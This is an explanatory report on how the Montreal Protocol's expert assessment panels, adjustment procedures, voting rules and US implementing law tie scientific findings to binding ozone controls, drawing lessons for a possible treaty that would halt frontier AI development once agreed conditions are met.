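# Scientific assessment panels as the trigger for revising treaty controls: the Montreal Protocol, the IPCC and a possible AI halt protocol

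## Background: the ozone treaties, scientific assessments and the idea of an AI halt protocol

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty that limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Every country in the world has signed it, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The states that have joined, called parties, must reassess the treaty's limits at least every four years with the help of reports from expert panels. They can then tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty without a new ratification. A treaty on AI could, in principle, use expert findings in a similar way to determine when an agreed halt to the development of the most capable models begins. No such treaty is in force, so most of the evidence on how expert findings can lead to changes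 in legal obligations has to come from the ozone treaties.

### How CFCs and halons destroy ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. About 90% of it lies more than six miles up, mostly in the stratosphere, where it absorbs UV-B, a band of ultraviolet radiation that damages DNA and can cause cancer. *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology* (Albritton and Kuijpers, 1999), a history by the Montreal Protocol's expert panels, cites a prediction from the early 1990s that a lasting 10% loss of ozone would be associated with 26% more non-melanoma skin cancer.

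Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Industrial chemists developed the first in 1928 to replace the hazardous gases then used in home refrigerators, and manufacturers later put CFCs into air conditioners, spray cans, plastic foam and cleaning fluids. Halons are related compounds that contain bromine and are used to put out fires. Their stability made both groups safe to handle but dangerous to ozone. According to *How do emissions of halogen source gases lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?*, an explainer from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the gases accumulate in the lower atmosphere because they hardly react there or dissolve in rain. Air currents slowly carry them up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet radiation breaks them apart and frees their chlorine and bromine.

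A free chlorine atom (Cl) then attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Overall, the reactions turn one ozone molecule and one loose oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules. The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again. NOAA's *What are the chlorine and bromine reactions that destroy stratospheric ozone?* estimates that a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. A faster version of the cycle operates near the poles. Reactions on the surfaces of icy winter clouds produce large amounts of chlorine monoxide (ClO), and when sunlight returns in spring, the ozone loss can reach 2 to 3% a day. This causes the Antarctic "ozone hole". Bromine is about 60 times as destructive as chlorine, atom for atom, which is why halons matter despite their small quantities.

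The lifetime of these gases in the air matters as much as their effect there. NOAA's *What emissions from human activities lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?* defines a gas's atmospheric lifetime as the time in which natural processes remove or convert about 63% of it. The lifetime is 52 years for CFC-11, 72 for halon-1301, 93 for CFC-113 and 102 for CFC-12. If all emissions stopped, the share of a gas left after *t* years would be e^(−t/L), where *L* is the lifetime, so about 61% of the CFC-12 would remain after 50 years. These long lifetimes also mean that a freeze on emissions at 1980s levels would have let the amount in the air keep rising for decades, until removal caught up with emissions.

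Industrial countries had to end almost all consumption of CFC-12 by 1996, yet its atmospheric abundance in 2020 was only 2.8% below the 1993 level. Chlorine loading, the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere in parts per billion by volume, is the usual measure for comparing control options. Chlorine entering the stratosphere peaked at 3.66 parts per billion in 1993 and had fallen 11% to 3.24 by 2020. In November 2026, NOAA (2026) ranked that year's Antarctic ozone hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Unusual weather caused the hole's large size, and the agency still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

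The damage also came with little warning. Benedick (2005), the protocol's chief US negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect on ozone. Once chlorine passed about 2 parts per billion, springtime ozone collapsed. British scientists reported the collapse in 1985, using measurements from Halley Bay in Antarctica. US and Japanese satellites had not revealed it because their computers automatically rejected readings so far below model predictions.

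### The Vienna Convention and the 1987 limits

The ozone treaties began with a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties and a procedure for further decisions but leaves specific limits to later treaties, or protocols, which states join separately. The *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) commits its parties to take "appropriate measures" against harmful changes to the ozone layer, cooperate in research and observation, and exchange information, but it does not limit any chemical.

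The lasting contribution of the 1985 Vienna Convention was a set of procedures for making and changing rules. A conference of the parties reviews the science and can adopt protocols. If the parties try for consensus and fail, they can amend the convention by a three-quarters vote or a protocol by a two-thirds vote, but an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Annexes on scientific, technical and administrative matters need no ratification and take effect after six months for every party that has not objected in writing.

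Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol opened in December 1986, and governments signed it on 16 September 1987 without proof of harm. According to Benedick, thirty years of records showed no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the mid-latitudes, and most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes. The case for limits was based on computer models whose predictions changed with each refinement.

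The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) gives the original terms, which covered eight chemicals:

| From | Five CFCs | Three halons |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | Freeze at the 1986 level | No limit |
| January 1992 | Freeze continues | Freeze at the 1986 level |
| July 1993 | 80% of the 1986 level | Freeze continues |
| July 1998 | 50% of the 1986 level | Freeze continues |

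Albritton and Kuijpers describe the 50% cut as applying to halons too, but the treaty text only freezes halons. The limits applied to consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. Separate limits on production allowed producers an extra 10%, later 15%, partly to supply developing countries. The treaty weighted each chemical by its estimated power to destroy ozone relative to CFC-11, so a tonne of CFC-115 counted as 0.6 tonnes. The cap applied to the weighted total for the group, so a country could choose which CFC to give up first. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year, known as Article 5 parties after the clause that covers them, could delay each step by ten years.

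These terms were too weak to solve the problem. In the projections of Albritton and Kuijpers, chlorine and bromine in the atmosphere show no peak under the original treaty or its first revision, and show one only with the second revision, in 1992. But the 1987 agreement did include a way for the parties to revise it.

### Assessments, adjustments and amendments

An assessment here is a periodic expert review of published research, written to inform government decisions. It seldom involves new experiments. The Montreal Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP) reports on the state of the ozone layer and the chemicals that affect it. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) reports on which reductions are technically and economically feasible. The SAP has released the executive summary of its latest report, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and the full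 volume is due at the end of 2026.

Assessments inform decisions about control measures, which are binding limits in a treaty, such as a cap on producing a chemical by a given date. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can change their control measures in two ways, and the difference matters for any treaty that might copy the design.

An adjustment changes the limits on chemicals that the protocol already controls. It binds all parties without ratification, including any that voted against it, and normally enters into force six months after they receive formal notice. An amendment changes the treaty itself, for example by adding a chemical, and binds only states that ratify it. The consolidated text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lists seven meetings that made adjustments between 1990 and 2018, and five that made amendments between 1990 and 2016.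 The parties used the adjustment procedure to replace the 50% cut in CFCs due in 1998 with an almost complete end to consumption in industrial countries from 1996. They used an amendment, agreed at Kigali in 2016, to add hydrofluorocarbons, which are substitutes for CFCs that do not deplete ozone but warm the climate.

Governments made adjustments more binding than new annexes under the Vienna Convention, which states can opt out of. A state that objects to an adjustment has to comply or leave the treaty.

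The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), established in 1988, reviews climate research for governments. Its reports inform climate negotiations, but they are less directly linked to binding limits than the ozone treaty's assessments are.

### Ways to tie a finding to a rule

"Based on science" can describe very different legal arrangements. Three of the rules below, listed from weakest to strongest, link a scientific finding to a change in obligations. The default measure takes effect on a set date without a finding, and negotiators can combine it with any of the others.

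| Rule | How it works | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Review trigger | An assessment obliges the parties to consider a change, but not to make it | A surveyor's report on a roof obliges the owners of a block of flats to meet; they may vote to do nothing |
| Evidence precondition | The parties may make a change only on the basis of an assessment | A pharmacist may sell an antibiotic only on prescription; the patient need not buy it |
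| Automatic trigger | A stated finding changes the parties' obligations without a further vote | A pension rises by whatever inflation rate the statistics office publishes |
| Default measure | A measure takes effect on a set date unless the parties vote to stop it | A magazine subscription renews every January unless the reader cancels |

If the parties cannot agree, a review trigger or an evidence precondition leaves the existing rule in place, so a state that wants no change only has to hold out. Under an automatic trigger or a default measure, the change goes ahead unless its opponents assemble the votes to stop it. With an automatic trigger, the parties are likely to argue at an earlier stage instead, over the exact wording of the finding and the choice of the experts who will make it.

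The 1987 protocol combined several of these mechanisms. It required the parties to reassess the limits every four years, which is a review trigger, and to base any adjustments on those assessments, which is an evidence precondition. The 50% cut in CFCs was a default measure, due in 1998 unless a large majority voted otherwise. The parties did not adopt an automatic trigger, so a panel's findings, however grave, could not change the limits until governments voted.

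### A halt protocol for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A halt protocol would be a treaty instrument that suspends the development of such models once its conditions are met. Unlike an immediate ban, it would have states agree on the terms first, and the halt would begin later or perhaps never. As of December 2026, no halt protocol is in force.

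The designers of an AI halt protocol would need a rule for when the halt starts, and the ozone record suggests they might want to fix that rule early, partly because negotiations take time. Formal talks on ozone controls opened in December 1986, and the first binding limit took effect two years and seven months later, in July 1989, even though the negotiators already had a framework convention to build on. If states opened talks on a halt only after an alarming finding about AI, they could easily finish too late.

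Another reason is that governments and companies defend their interests more firmly as a decision approaches. Benedick describes governments that used scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, and European delegations that included chemical company executives as official members. In a dispute over whether to halt AI, the leading states and companies would have the most to lose and the strongest motive to contest the evidence. They might accept a condition for a halt more readily while it is still hypothetical that it will be met and nobody knows who will be ahead. A government that thinks a halt unnecessary could also sign, expecting that the condition will never be met.

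Choosing the condition is harder. If the ozone negotiators had made their limits depend on proof that CFCs were destroying ozone, they would have had to wait until March 1988, when, by Benedick's account, an international scientific review established the cause beyond dispute. By then the Antarctic hole was already opening every spring, and long-lived chlorine in the atmosphere would go on destroying ozone for decades. A condition for AI would presumably have to refer to something measurable before serious harm occurs. More would also depend on it than on any single ozone finding. The parties to the Montreal Protocol were counting tonnes of known chemicals and could tighten their limits in steps, correcting mistakes at the next review. A halt is much closer to all or nothing. A false alarm would stop valuable work across an entire industry, and a missed warning would leave the protocol unused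 when states needed it.

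## The treaty clauses that tie revisions to assessments

Three provisions of the Montreal Protocol connect expert findings to binding limits. Article 6 requires the parties to reassess their control measures. Article 2(9) sets out how they may adjust the limits on chemicals already in the treaty, and Article 2(10) sets out how they may add other chemicals. The 1987 text also scheduled a cut, in Article 2(4), that would take effect without any further decision.

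### Article 6: the duty to assess

Under Article 6 of the original Montreal Protocol, as printed by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, the parties "shall assess" the control measures beginning in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, they must convene panels of experts in those fields and decide the panels' membership and terms of reference. The panels then have a year to report their conclusions to the parties through the treaty's secretariat.

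Expert panels review the evidence, but governments have the legal duty to assess the limits. They do this at the meetings of the parties, whose functions under Article 11 include this assessment. The panels have no vote, and Article 2 does not give them a right to propose new limits.

The negotiators wanted the first review soon. The treaty entered into force on 1 January 1989, and the parties had to hold their first meeting within a year and establish the panels there. A note in a 1987 negotiating draft from UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, had suggested an earlier date, 1989, for the first scientific review. The parties must reassess at least every four years, but they can do so sooner if the science advances quickly.

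### Article 2(9): how an adjustment becomes binding

Under the current Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol, the parties may change the limits on production and consumption based on the Article 6 assessments. They may also change the weights that the treaty gives chemicals for their power to destroy ozone and to warm the climate. The climate weights are a later addition to the 1987 text.

The procedure starts with a proposal, which the secretariat must send to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. At the meeting the parties must make every effort to reach consensus, which in most treaty practice means no party formally objects. They may vote only if those efforts fail. The depositary, here the UN Secretary-General, then notifies the parties of the result. The adjustment enters into force six months after that notice, unless the decision sets another date.

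The six months run from the notice, not the meeting, so adjustments take effect more than six months after the parties adopt them. The parties adopted their first adjustments in London on 29 June 1990. The US Marine Mammal Commission's copy of the decision, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), says they took effect on 7 March 1991. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) gives 5 August 1996 for the adjustments adopted on 7 December 1995, and its *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment* (1997) gives 5 June 1998 for those of September 1997. Each round took about eight to nine months. Since proposals also require six months' advance notice, a government that wants an adjustment can expect to wait about fourteen months before it binds anyone. A halt protocol would need much shorter periods, or some interim measure, if its drafters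 wanted development to stop soon after an alarming finding.

The treaty does not define what it means for an adjustment to be "based on" an assessment, and it sets up no body to check whether one is. The parties address the requirement by reciting it. The London decision opens by stating that the parties are acting "on the basis of assessments made pursuant to Article 6", and the consolidated text, the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, uses the same formula for all six meetings that made adjustments from 1990 to 2007. The condition rules out an adjustment made without any assessment, but the governments making the adjustment decide how well the findings must support it.

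### Voting rules, and whether anyone has used them

If consensus failed, the 1987 text required a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, and that majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. In 1990 the parties replaced the consumption test with a double majority. The two-thirds must now include a majority of the Article 5 parties that vote and a majority of the other parties that vote. Because the voting rule is part of the treaty, changing it required an amendment, which states had to ratify.

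Suppose a treaty has 120 parties, 90 developing countries and 30 industrial ones, and all of them vote. An adjustment needs 80 votes under either rule. Under the 1987 rule, three industrial countries that together account for 55% of consumption could block it even if the other 117 parties voted in favour. Under the 1990 rule, those three could not block it alone, but any 15 industrial countries could, because the other 15 would not be a majority of the 30.

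Requiring a separate majority of developing countries would make no difference in this example. Industrial countries can supply at most 30 of the 80 votes, so at least 50 of the 90 developing countries must already be in favour. The requirement would matter if the two groups were closer in size. With 60 parties in each, an adjustment could reach 80 votes with the support of only 20 developing countries, and the double majority rule would block it.

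As far as the record shows, the parties have never needed either rule. Kemp (2014), in *Framework for the Future*, a study of voting in climate negotiations, lists the Montreal Protocol among the agreements that allow majority votes but have passed every decision by consensus. *Obstructionist Tactics in Decision-Making* (2024), a briefing on the plastics treaty talks, cites Kemp's later work for the same finding through 2016. The news outlet Grist has reported that the protocol "didn't vote on anything until 2016", which implies a vote that year, but Grist seems to have misread "through 2016".

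The main decision of 2016 was the Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, which the parties reached by consensus, according to *Parties Amend Montreal Protocol to Address HFCs*, a news report from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). *Montreal Protocol MOP 28* (2016), from IISD's Earth Negotiations Bulletin, reports that delegates in the closing session worked on the text until 6:54 on a Saturday morning and then adopted it, and it mentions no vote. Neither Kemp nor the plastics briefing covers the 2018 adjustments, the only ones since.

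An unused voting rule can still affect negotiations. Kemp argues that under pure consensus, a government that objects can hold out until it gets what it wants. If the others can vote, that government risks losing, so it has a reason to settle while it can still bargain. In a large sample of international institutions that Kemp cites, 79% practised consensus but only 47% had it in their rules. Evidently, many institutions that could vote choose not to. These figures fit Kemp's argument, but they would fit equally well if governments disliked votes and diluted proposals until nobody objected.

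The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, is a more telling comparison because its parties can add a chemical to its list only by consensus. According to *Obstructionist Tactics in Decision-Making*, a very small number of parties have blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos for 17 years, although it meets the treaty's scientific criteria. In 2023 other parties tried to create a new annex to which a three-quarters majority could add chemicals. Opponents used points of order, appeals and secret ballots to delay the decision until the last night of the meeting, and the proposal then fell seven votes short. The asbestos case shows that a scientific finding can achieve little when a single government can block the response. It cannot prove that the threat of a vote made the ozone adjustments possible, because the two treaties differ in much besides their voting rules.

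### Article 2(10): adding chemicals

The parties must also base any decision to add a chemical to the treaty on the Article 6 assessments. They add it through the Vienna Convention's amendment procedure, so the new limits bind only the states that ratify them.

The original 1987 text was less clear than the current one about whether adding a chemical required ratification. One sentence of Article 2(10) said that a decision to add a chemical would take effect once two-thirds of the parties voting had accepted it. Read alone, that sentence could have bound the parties that were outvoted, even if they never ratified the change. However, the same paragraph also referred to the convention's amendment procedure, which requires ratification. The sentence no longer appears in the consolidated text.

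Methyl bromide, a fumigant that farmers inject into soil before planting, went through both procedures. The parties added it to the treaty by amendment in 1992, then used an adjustment in 1997 to require industrial countries to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, with exemptions for critical uses. A legislature therefore has to approve the control of a chemical once, and governments can later tighten the limits without its approval.

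Adding a chemical to the treaty can take years even before ratification begins. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin traces the Kigali Amendment, adopted in 2016, to a 2009 proposal by Micronesia and Mauritius.

### Why governments agreed to be bound without ratifying

Analysts disagree about whether such a procedure is desirable. Some welcome a way around consensus, while *Treaty Amendment Procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, describes a worry that states, especially those with few diplomats, could be bound by obligations they never consented to. In the ozone case the states did consent, in the sense that each ratified a treaty containing Article 2(9). They gave up the chance to refuse a particular change later, but only within narrow limits set by the text.

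An adjustment can change the quantities, dates and weights for chemicals already on the list, which had eight entries in 1987, but it cannot add a chemical or create a new kind of duty. Governments also knew that the limits were likely to tighten, because the preamble named the elimination of these chemicals as the ultimate objective. The original voting rule protected the largest consumers, which had the most to lose from tighter limits, by letting countries that together accounted for more than half of consumption block any adjustment.

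There was also a practical reason to let adjustments take effect without ratification. The ozone layer responds to the world's total emissions, and an adjustment changes the limits for all parties on the same day. Ratification is slow and uneven, so if each of the seven rounds of adjustments had needed it, states would have been working to different limits for years after every meeting.

A government that dislikes an adjustment can still withdraw from the treaty, but the trade rules make that expensive. Article 4 of the 1987 text required every party to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. From 1993, parties could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when they calculated their consumption, so each tonne sold to a non-party counted against the seller's limit. A state that left over one limit would have lost export markets and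 found it harder to buy the chemicals abroad.

### Limits in domestic law: the US example

An adjustment binds states, but a chemical company answers to national law. Each country therefore needs some way to turn a new international limit into a domestic one, and the United States wrote such a mechanism into its Clean Air Act in 1990. The clause, section 606, appears in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. It states that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "shall" issue a stricter schedule for phasing out a chemical in any of three situations:

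- The EPA head determines, from credible current science including any assessment under the Montreal Protocol, that a stricter schedule may be necessary to protect health and the environment.
- The EPA head determines that a stricter schedule is practicable because substitutes are available.
- The parties modify the protocol to include a faster schedule than the one in US law.

Anyone may petition the agency to use this power. The agency then has 180 days to grant or refuse the petition. If it grants the petition, it must issue final rules within a year.

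The US clause is stronger than the treaty in one respect. Under the treaty, governments may ignore an alarming assessment, but under the US clause the EPA must adopt a stricter schedule once its head has determined that one may be necessary. This first situation still depends on an official's willingness to make the determination. The third situation, a decision by the treaty's parties, comes closest to an automatic trigger because the agency must act without making its own judgement about the science.

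Congress was more cautious about methyl bromide. After the 1997 adjustment, it ordered the EPA to phase out the chemical on a schedule "in accordance with, but not more stringent than" the protocol's schedule as of 21 October 1998. By fixing the date, Congress accepted the 1997 adjustment without approving later ones in advance.

A dispute over the same chemical tested how far US courts would enforce decisions the parties made after ratification. In November 2003 the parties deadlocked over which critical uses to exempt from the coming ban, and they settled it at an extraordinary meeting the following March. They granted the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005, of which 7,659 could be newly produced and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The EPA then authorised the full 7,659 tonnes. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the parties'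 decisions obliged the agency to count existing stocks first and reserve them for critical uses. One of its experts estimated that the new production would cause more than 10 deaths and 2,000 cases of nonfatal skin cancer.

The group lost its case, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that such decisions are political commitments, which governments can press in negotiations but US courts cannot enforce. Judge Randolph reasoned that if the decisions counted as law, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. He imagined a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel. If delegates to a later meeting agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, nobody would think that American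 law had changed.

The ruling does not cover adjustments. Both sides agreed that the disputed decisions were not adjustments, and the court noted that Congress had expressly included adjustments in the Clean Air Act's definition of the protocol. The constitutional objection could still apply to them, because a statute that gives legal force to future adjustments also allows a meeting of mostly foreign governments to change what American companies may do. The court did not decide whether that is permissible, and Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the holding was "precise and limited". Cotter (2008) argued in the *Wisconsin International Law Journal* that the court's refusal to enforce the parties' decisions itself violated the separation of powers.

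The case suggests that treaty wording alone would not be enough for a halt protocol. The United States, and any other country with a similar constitution, would need a statute beforehand that named the international decision or finding that starts a halt and specified what an agency must do next. Otherwise, a company ordered to stop training a model could argue in court that the order had no legal basis.

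### What "may decide" leaves open, and the default cut of 1987

Under Article 6 the parties "shall assess" the controls, and under Article 2(9) they "may decide" whether to change them. The review trigger in Article 6 and the evidence precondition in Article 2(9) therefore create no duty to change the limits, even together. Governments would be in breach if they never held an assessment, but not if they discussed a grave report and left every limit unchanged. The parties made no adjustments between 2007 and 2018, a period in which Article 6 required at least two assessments.

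Article 2(4) of the 1987 text worked the other way round. The 50% cut in CFCs due in July 1998 would apply "unless the Parties decide otherwise". Stopping it required the votes of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those in favour of stopping it had to account for at least two-thirds of the parties' CFC consumption. The parties also had to take the Article 6 assessments into account when deciding. The earlier freeze and 20% cut had no such clause.

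These thresholds strongly favoured the cut. Countries with just over a third of consumption could save it, however many others wanted to abandon it. Under the earlier UNEP draft, opponents representing only half of consumption could have stopped it, so its defenders would have needed more than half. The final text also made it harder to cancel the cut than to deepen it, because tightening the limits required the support of countries representing only half of consumption.

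The parties never tested the clause before replacing it, well ahead of 1998, with the phase-out schedule in what is now Article 2A. They cannot vote to cancel that schedule in the way Article 2(4) allowed, but the schedule exempts uses that they agree are essential. A country that wants to keep using CFCs for such a purpose has to persuade the others to permit it, and if they cannot agree, the ban applies.

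## How the ozone panels are chosen and reach their findings

The parties to the Montreal Protocol set the rules for their expert panels at their meetings, and the arrangements differ by panel. Scientists from universities and government agencies assess the state of the ozone layer, while engineers from industry do much of the work on substitutes. Governments do not negotiate the wording of either group's findings.

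### From four panels to three

UNEP set up the first panels at a meeting in The Hague in October 1988, before the treaty was in force. Its executive director, Mostafa Tolba, told the parties in May 1989 that this would get them the information they needed as early as possible. According to UNEP's *Report of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1989), the parties endorsed four panels, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. They also agreed to invite more experts, especially from developing countries, and the Soviet Union put forward six of its own experts.

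Under the original terms of reference, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI*, the panels' chairs selected the experts and took charge of an executive summary of about ten pages for policymakers. The terms also required the technical panel to look beyond the 1987 limits and explore all options for phasing out the controlled chemicals.

Once the panels had finished, a working group of the parties was to merge their four reports into one and prepare recommendations on the limits. Tolba also planned for a group of his senior advisers to review the reports before they became final, which would have given UNEP, but not the parties, a chance to influence the text. Today the panels' co-chairs merge the reports into a synthesis report, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer*, a guide for new delegates and panel members.

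In 1990 the technology and economics panels merged to form TEAP, which left three panels:

| | Scientific Assessment Panel | Environmental Effects Assessment Panel | TEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The parties endorse the co-chairs, who plan the authorship with a steering group | The parties endorse the co-chairs; under the 1989 terms, the chair selected the experts | The parties nominate and appoint the panel's members; committee co-chairs appoint committee members |
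| Who writes | Lead authors and their chapter teams | Panel members, with some co-authors | Committees organised by industrial use, and the panel itself |
| Who reviews | Outside scientists | The other chapters' authors, then outside scientists | The panel reviews committee reports; outside specialists also review many of them |
| Who settles the text | Scientists, at a week-long meeting | The panel | The experts, by consensus |

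The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers the consequences of ozone loss for health, crops, oceans and materials. It is small and had 25 members in the late 1990s, mostly university researchers who studied how light affects living things and chemicals. Albritton and Kuijpers recount that 102 researchers contributed to its 1998 report and 70 outsiders reviewed the draft.

### How scientists settle the scientific assessment

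The parties influence the Scientific Assessment Panel's membership mainly by choosing its four co-chairs. In 2023, for example, they endorsed Lucy Carpenter of the United Kingdom and Kenneth Jucks of the United States for four-year terms, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/21*. The present co-chairs work at the University of York, the University of Rwanda, NASA and NOAA. Since two of the four work for the US government, the panel's independence depends more on its procedure than on its distance from the state.

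The co-chairs plan the report with a steering group of researchers and recruit lead authors, who assemble a team for each chapter. For the 2026 assessment, the teams wrote three drafts. Outside scientists reviewed the second and third, and review editors joined the authors when they met to discuss the first set of outside comments. The last step was a meeting in Geneva from 20 to 24 July 2026 to settle the executive summary, the part most delegates are likely to read.

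NOAA's timetable for the assessment includes no stage where governments approve the text. The parties receive the finished summary through the secretariat, and their working group "can not change the reports", according to UN System-Wide Earthwatch's *Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol* (2000), a profile written for a review of scientific advice in the UN. At the IPCC, by contrast, government representatives negotiate the summaries for policymakers line by line.

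Governments still influence the reports by choosing the questions. For the 2026 report they gave the scientific panel ten topics, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/3*. One was to compare the emissions that countries report with those implied by measurements of the atmosphere, and to look for unknown sources. The last was any other matter relevant to the ozone treaties, so the panel can raise, without asking permission, issues that the governments did not foresee.

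This arrangement protects the findings from bargaining, but governments might also find it easier to reject a summary they had no part in writing. They have seldom rejected the ozone panels' findings. UN System-Wide Earthwatch quotes the secretariat's claim that up to 2000 no meeting of the parties had disputed the panels' scientific or technical consensus. The secretariat helps to run the process it was judging, and the parties did quarrel over methyl bromide in the following years. Even so, disagreements over the findings were rare in the protocol's first decade or so, when the parties made most of their adjustments.

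### TEAP's committees and terms of reference

TEAP is organised around the uses of the chemicals. Each technical options committee covers one or more industries and reports on what could replace the controlled substances there. In 1990 there were five, for aerosols and sterilants, foams, halons, refrigeration and air conditioning, and solvents. The parties added committees on economics in 1991 and methyl bromide in 1993. After several mergers there are again five:

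- flexible and rigid foams
- fire suppression
- methyl bromide
- medical and chemical uses
- refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps.

Each committee has about 20 members and two co-chairs. The co-chairs also sit on TEAP, whose 18 to 22 members include a few senior experts in subjects that the committees do not cover. About half the members of each body should come from Article 5 parties. Members are unpaid volunteers. Employers cover the costs of experts from industrial countries, and the parties pay for those from developing countries.

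Governments have more control over who sits on TEAP than over who sits on its committees. Only governments can nominate people to TEAP, and the meeting of the parties appoints them for up to four years at a time. Governments can also nominate people to a committee, but its co-chairs decide in consultation with TEAP, and they accept nominees only if they need their expertise. To guide nominations, TEAP publishes a table each year of the expertise it has and lacks.

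The current terms of reference date from 2012, when the parties adopted the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*. Under these terms TEAP "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy", and it does not judge the merit of national plans. Its members serve as individuals and take no instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups. A current representative of a party cannot be a member. Reports must reflect a consensus and include any minority views. Outsiders may submit information but cannot observe the meetings, and drafts stay within the panel and its committees unless they decide to share them. TEAP may correct facts in a committee's finished report and add its own comments, but must otherwise pass the text to the parties unchanged.

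The panels' technical advice is closer to policy than these rules suggest. In 1990, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/13*, the parties asked the technology panel for the earliest technically feasible dates for phasing out methyl chloroform, an industrial solvent, and for the costs. The panel's answer is not formally a recommendation, but a government that wants a later date than the one the panel gives has to explain why.

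TEAP's outside review is also weaker than the scientific panel's. Albritton and Kuijpers write that the 1998 committee reports were peer-reviewed, but that only the panel itself reviewed the volume combining the committees' summaries. UN System-Wide Earthwatch describes the 1998 report as "reviewed internally and not peer-reviewed". When a committee already includes many of the leading specialists in a field such as fire suppression, there may be few qualified reviewers outside it. The quality of the advice then depends heavily on how well members check one another.

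### Annual reports and extra tasks

Besides its assessment every four years, TEAP reports annually on technical progress in replacing the controlled substances. It normally finishes this report in May or June, just before the parties' working group meets. The parties also give it many separate tasks. A schedule from the Ozone Secretariat has 23 entries for 2026, on subjects from propellants for asthma inhalers to the world's remaining stocks of halons for aircraft. TEAP can set up a task force for short-term questions, but the parties must confirm any task force that is to last longer than a year.

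Some of these tasks bring the experts close to deciding individual cases. A country that wants to keep using methyl bromide after the phase-out date must apply by 24 January. The parties' criteria are that losing the chemical would significantly disrupt the market and that the user has no feasible and acceptable alternative. Around May the methyl bromide committee publishes its initial view of whether the use meets these criteria. The country can respond, the committee makes a final recommendation, and the parties decide at the end of the year. Similar reviews cover exemptions for CFCs and other chemicals, where the test is whether the use is necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society.

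Every three years, TEAP also estimates how much money developing countries will need to meet their obligations. The parties then negotiate the budget of the Multilateral Fund, which pays for those countries' transition. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier funding, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They also reduced the panel's workload by having its methyl bromide and foams committees report only every two years, unless the parties need something sooner.

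### Parson's explanation of why TEAP worked

In 1979, long before TEAP existed, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences each published a study of how far CFC use could fall. RAND estimated that the United States could cut its use by at most 25%, whatever the price, and the academy's committee estimated 50%. Industrial countries had to end almost all CFC consumption by 1996.

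The policy scholar Edward Parson discusses the two studies in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Both relied on surveys and interviews with industry, and the academy's committee included a few industry experts. Experts' opinions varied widely, but both studies supported the industry's position that cuts would be difficult, costly and dangerous. Advocates of deeper cuts could not refute this because the companies held the detailed knowledge of refrigerators, foams and solvents.

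A company has little reason to lend its best engineers to a body that may recommend restrictions on it. According to Parson, TEAP and the technology panel that preceded it overcame this because governments had already adopted the 50% cut. The cut seriously threatened firms that used CFCs, especially in the United States, where they had already given up aerosol sprays, the one large use that was easy to replace. These firms needed substitutes quickly, and calls for even tighter limits added to the urgency. The panel's working groups had more expertise on each use than even the largest firm, and they let competitors work on a common problem with protection from antitrust law. Members also learned where the market was heading and earned the respect of their peers.

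Engineers who came for these reasons often found that reductions could go further and faster than anyone had thought, and their estimates usually proved accurate or slightly cautious. Many went home and persuaded others in their industry to switch. The panel thereby changed the thing it was measuring, which was how large a cut was feasible. A scientific assessment does not affect how fast chlorine destroys ozone, but engineers looking for a way to clean circuit boards without CFCs may find one and make a larger cut feasible.

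Parson derives three conditions for success:

- The problem has to be hard enough that firms benefit from working on it together, and narrow enough for a group of specialists to solve.
- Members' expertise has to overlap enough for them to judge one another's claims, while their interests differ enough to give them a reason to do so.
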